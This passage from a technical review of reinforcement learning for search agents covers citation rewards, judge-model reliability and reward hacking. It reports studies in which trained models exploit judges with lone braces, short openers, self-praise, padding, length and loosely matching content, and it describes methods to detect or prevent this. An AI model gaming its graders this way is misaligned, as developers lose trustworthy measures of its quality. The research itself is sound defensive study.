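| Outcome reward and CaRR | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| EG-GRPO | 32.3 | 34.3 |

This is also an outside test of CaRR. It still beat the outcome reward, but by 1.3 and 1.9 points instead of the 8.0 and 6.0 that its developers measured at the same text limit. The training questions, worked examples and judge differed, so CaRR's benefit seems to depend on the set-up.

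EG-GRPO rewards an agent for finding evidence but not for citing it. The judge checks the text that the search tools returned, and the final answer needs no citations. An agent could therefore find every fact and still cite the wrong page for each one.

Luo and colleagues also found that, in a sample from their training questions, the median correct rollout had retrieved only 42% of the listed facts, compared with 26% for the median wrong one. Agents can evidently answer correctly without all the evidence, but some of the missing facts may be unnecessary. For example, one question asks which journal published a certain article on African literature, and its list of facts includes the release year of the film *Lincoln*. Skipping that fact is a shortcut only if the developer wants the agent to verify every clue.

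### Building the rubric from evidence

Open research questions don't contain a chain of conditions that a model can split into statements. For these questions, *DEEPRUBRIC*, from June 2026, collects evidence before writing the question. A model divides a topic into narrower questions and retrieves documents for each, producing a tree with about 55 nodes. It then uses some of the evidence at the ends of the branches to write both a research question and a rubric. The average rubric has seven criteria. Slightly over half are factual and come with supporting documents, so the judge doesn't have to rely on its own memory.

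To test the rubrics, the team took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. Rubrics from the evidence trees failed to score the original above the altered version in 6.1% of cases, compared with 13.2% for rubrics that a model wrote after seeing the question and running searches on it. Rubrics from the trees therefore make it harder for an agent to earn credit for false details.

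But this checks only the report's facts. The judge compares the report with the rubric's documents, whereas CaRR compares each statement with the pages the agent cited. A report can therefore meet the criterion by stating a fact correctly, even if it cites the wrong page. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a separate citation reward to address that problem.

### Whether training makes citations better or worse

The evidence on outcome rewards is mixed. *MCite-RL* (2026) found that, for agents that retrieve images and text, citation precision rose slightly without a citation reward but soon levelled off. Adding a citation reward raised precision further.

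*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tests whether a citation shows where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan compared Search-R1, ReSearch and another agent, R-Search, with the Qwen model from which all three started. Each model answered a question from five passages. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and checked whether the citation moved there. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker, but after the change it cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode instead.

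The original model moved its citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 3% on a fourth dataset, which uses web text. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ detectably from the original model, and R-Search was 3 points worse on the web text. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so a large improvement is unlikely. However, the agents could not run their own searches. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so citing it is not clearly wrong.

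In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found a much larger effect in language models that are not search agents. The share of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models. Reward hacking would produce this pattern if evaluators favored answers that looked well sourced, but the models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources they didn't know. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study didn't change the reward during training.

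Rewards that check citations seem to raise the measured rate of support. On SQAv2, reinforcement learning raised the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent's citation precision from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. As with DR Tulu, some of this gain could come from copying the wording of snippets. The judge's instructions for full support describe the claim and the matching parts of the snippet as "almost identical", so a judge that follows them literally would give an accurate paraphrase only partial credit.

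## Writing to please the judge model

Many rewards for search agents now depend on a judge model's verdicts, so an agent can raise its score by writing whatever the judge tends to accept. Judge models have still worked better than F1 for short answers. For long answers scored against a rubric, several studies from 2026 found that the training judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse by other measures. The models in those studies had no search tools, so applying the findings to search agents is an inference.

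### Short answers: a judge model instead of F1

Wan and colleagues, at the company Pokee AI, trained agents that search the live web. They compared F1 with a judge model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found mistakes in both directions:

| Question | Gold answer | Agent's answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director's birthday | June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | 0.67 |
| The illustrator of an Oz book | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 |
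| An island's population in 2020 | 56000 | 56,000 | 0 |
| Which stanza of a poem | 2 | Second | 0 |

The answer with the wrong year scored 0.67 because two of its three words match the correct answer. The zero for "56,000" is odd, since F1 as the paper defines it removes punctuation before comparing. The program probably split the number at the comma. A developer could fix that, but the answer with the wrong year would still score 0.67.

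One paper replaced F1 as the training reward with verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and evaluated the agents with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs five times as much. Over three runs, agents trained on these verdicts did much better than those trained on F1, but the paper shows this only as curves. Its headline gain, from 61.4% to 71.07%, also includes the effects of a different training algorithm, better training questions, and a more forgiving treatment of errors at test time.

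The two Gemini models gave the same verdict on 1,148 of the 1,176 answers, or 97.62%. Wan and colleagues checked the other 28 by hand:

| Mistake | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flash-Lite accepted a wrong answer | 4 |
| Flash-Lite rejected a correct answer | 11 |
| Flash rejected a correct answer | 13 |

The cheap judge was therefore about as reliable as the expensive one on these answers. The researchers also checked 100 of Flash's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. But if both models accepted the same wrong answer, the comparison counted it as agreement, and two models from one family may well share mistakes. As with MaskSearch, the evaluation might have missed a habit that fooled the training judge.

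The agent had little opportunity to please the judge with its writing, because the agent's prompt asked for the final answer without explanations. Under the evaluation prompt, the judge must mark hedged answers wrong and ignore extra text that doesn't contradict the gold answer. A list of rival candidates should count as a contradiction.

### Why agreement before training is not enough

A figure like 97.62% describes only the answers in the test. Training then favors whatever the judge wrongly accepts, as with CaRR's judge. Flash-Lite's four lenient mistakes make up only 0.34% of the sample, but if they shared a feature that the agent could reproduce, training could make that feature far more common.

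*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an extreme case outside search agents. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each answer against a reference solution. The model being trained ended up writing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them. MaskSearch trained its search agent with the same judge model and reported better answers, so a weakness in the judge doesn't always lead to exploitation.

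Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, without search tools, on math problems with whole-number answers. One judge was a small DeepSeek model, and another was a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs on hard problems, and the DeepSeek judge in only one. The verifier accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems, while the DeepSeek judge accepted it for 13%. Ordinary answers are almost never just a brace, so the accuracy test didn't reveal this weakness.

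A judge's agreement with human labels can also look better than it is if a developer measures it on the examples used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agreement was 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. An automatic optimizer that rewrote prompts then raised an agent's score by adopting phrasing that the judge scored highly, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning or web search.

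Judge models can also be exploited through length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, above all length, the most common form of reward hacking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model without search tools was trained to imitate conversation. Against a 3-billion-parameter judge, it learned to write implausibly long, repetitive replies and to put alternative replies in parentheses, much as some search agents list several answers. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. All these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but it was too expensive to use in training, so no policy could adapt to it.

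Training on a judge's verdicts can also improve accuracy. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,000 factual questions, with a judge comparing its answers to the gold answers. The model had no search tools. Its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions rose from 18.9% to 23.6%. Its responses grew longer at first but later returned to about their original length.

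### When the judge accepts a criterion that the answer doesn't meet

A judge using a rubric gives many verdicts on each answer, and any of them can be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without search tools, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions.

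One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used as rewards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

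Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares include some noise, because a judge that scores a borderline criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it for the first time even though the policy hasn't changed. They can also rise because real improvements become rarer. But scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirm that the answers got worse under the weaker judge. The score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the run with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and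 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way.

On a separate set of expert-labeled examples, the panel's joint verdicts were about as close to the experts' labels as GPT-OSS-120B's were, and GPT-4o-mini's were further off. Some of the apparent exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

Across the four runs, there were 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, which fell into three types. The examples here are made up and use the criterion "names the company that distributed 'Revenge' and says where its headquarters are":

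| Judge's mistake | Share | Example of an answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | Names the company but not the city |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Lists the company's offices without saying which is the headquarters |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Discusses music distribution in San Francisco |

The judges accepted partial answers even though their instructions required every part of a criterion to be met. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many grading mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made nearly the same mix of mistakes, and that mix hardly changed during training. The policy could keep increasing its reward by exploiting the same few kinds of mistake, so it did not need to find new ones.

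Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each question, then compared how likely the policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write good answers without it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training. It would be harder to apply to a search agent, whose text also depends on what it retrieves.

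### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric fails to mention. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, had changed as follows:

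| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that most criteria reward an answer for containing something. In a sample of 500 rubrics, these criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Suppose the split is 90 to 10. An answer that covers half of the required points and makes no errors scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. A longer answer that covers 80% of the points but fails every check for errors scores 0.72.

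The model's behavior fits this explanation. During training, the share of content criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the error criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its medical answers became 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations. They did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

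The judging instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. When judging without a rubric, the panel was told to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Some readers would accept extra length for better coverage, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

Rubric-based benchmarks can miss this problem. The same medical model improved on HealthBench, where criteria about content carry 76.1% of the weight. Two of the four benchmarks used for DR Tulu, HealthBench and ResearchQA, are based on rubrics, so part of a search agent's gain on them could come from adding material. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics include negative criteria, which partly address this imbalance.

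### Planting biases in a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, without search tools, on this reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (planted feature present)

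A second judge checked for the planted feature, which was a set of particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a specific output structure. Because the program recorded the rubric score separately, the team could see when the total reward rose without it. The model exploited the bias in six of eight settings. The table shows the training step at which the exploit began:

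| Planted bias | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | Did not occur | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Output structure | 301 | Did not occur |

Self-praise appeared late, probably because it was more common in bad answers than in good ones early in training, so the reward for quality initially discouraged it. The particular words and the blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers. Once an exploit had started, its frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The output structure spread more slowly, and the model also had trouble producing it on request.

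Wan and colleagues stopped training at 320 steps, and a habit such as self-praise might take longer to appear. Step counts from different projects aren't directly comparable, but finding no such habit after a few hundred steps doesn't show that a judge is safe for longer training.

Self-praise did the most damage. The model trained with it on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a planted bias and 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a model as judge, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. A second judge can evidently fail to detect the problem, or have the same bias.

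The experiment shows that a policy will find a planted bias worth half a point, but it doesn't show that real judges have biases that large. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a report of similar behavior without a planted bias. In He and colleagues' work on instruction following, models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect hacking from training logs. It is given the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate rubric score. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began. The best version found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. The best general coding agent was off by 33, and a monitor that examined each step separately failed to detect three of the six exploits.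 Each run contained exactly one planted bias, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm or how well it would work with several biases together.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by changing them at every step. Before calculating the reward, their method removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three. It scores all the rollouts for a question on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. It needs no extra calls to the judge.

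They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, without search tools, on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. With the full rubric, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. In the table, "late" means the average of Claude's scores over steps 400 to 600, in percent:

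| Model and subject | Full rubric, best step | Full rubric, late | 30% removed, late | 50% removed, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the ordinary run scored higher at its best step than either dropout run did late in training. A developer who can occasionally have a stronger judge grade outputs would therefore gain more from stopping training near the best step than from using dropout. Dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop.

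The method also leaves the incentive in place, because each criterion still contributes the same share of the reward on average over many random subsets. An empty template that satisfies "well organized" therefore still earns reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by making the reward for any single criterion less reliable, but they present this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

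Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the effect of removing criteria at random. If two criteria both reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time. Removing similar criteria together lowers that to 50%, and it improved Claude's scores further for every model size and both subjects. Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than the full rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the rollouts also did worse than the unchanged rubric, at 27.0% against 28.2% on the medical questions.

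The benefit may be smaller for search agents. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues sampled had about 26 criteria each, and Yang and colleagues drew their rubrics from the same collection. Rubrics in *DEEPRUBRIC* average seven, so removing half would leave three or four, perhaps too few to cover what makes a report good. The experiments also don't show how dropout affects citations, because the 8-billion and 4-billion-parameter models had no search tools and met fewer than 1% of the criteria that asked for citations, with or without dropout.

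### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A developer could also look for loopholes before training. Lyu and colleagues argue that a policy can only learn an exploit if it already produces the pattern now and then and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates and call the result the pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts

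With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.5% of responses but gets past the judge 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the second gets past the judge more reliably.

Lyu and colleagues tested these predictions on 14 known patterns, such as a lone brace or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in six of those runs, and the policy's rate of producing each pattern did so in two. In four further runs where a rule blocked one pattern, predictions made before training were right three times.

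However, the untrained model almost never produced these patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one, and in three runs without any preparation, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. The team first had to teach the model the patterns by including them in about a quarter of its training examples. Six later runs used only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The method predicted the first exploit in all six, but it can only predict patterns that someone has thought to test.

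All the exploits occurred on hard problems, where a wrong answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group. Under Lyu and colleagues' formula, a single accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts six.

Search agents often train on questions like these. Wan and colleagues, for example, kept hard questions that their starting agent rarely got right. Their final agent used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but the only accepted answer in a group still gets more than three times the advantage of an accepted answer in a group with six. Filtering for hard questions makes training more efficient, but it may also make any loophole in the judge more rewarding.

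### Evidence from search agents

There is little direct evidence that search agents write to please a judge. The closest case is CaRR without its connection check, where the agent reportedly earned rubric credit for irrelevant facts, but it exploited a gap in the scoring rather than the judge's taste in writing. The DR Tulu version without fine-tuning did worse on the benchmarks than expected from its training reward, and one of several possible reasons is that it adapted to the training judge.

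No published study seems to have measured whether longer reports or self-praise earn a search agent higher scores from a judge model. Longer output alone would be weak evidence that an agent is writing to please the judge. When Wan and colleagues added harder questions, their agent's rollouts grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but that count includes reasoning and tool calls, and the agent also learned to search for more things at once. Its final answers were meant to be short.

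Developers of report-writing agents have taken some precautions against lenient judging. *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its judge not to reward a report for merely mentioning related topics, to prevent the loose matching that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a report-writing agent that gets most of its reward from a judge trained for the purpose. Its developers first let judges rate each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied. Judges agreed least with one another, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied". DR Tulu's judge uses a similar three-level scale, so a search agent may gain unearned credit most easily through partial ratings.

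An agent with a search engine could pad a report without losing citation credit. Every added claim needs a source, which might limit padding, but the agent can find sources for any number of true but irrelevant claims. To test for this, a developer could take reports from early and late in training, delete the self-praise and the passages that don't help answer the question, and have the training judge grade them again. If the late reports lose much more of their score than the early ones, the agent has learned to write for the judge.
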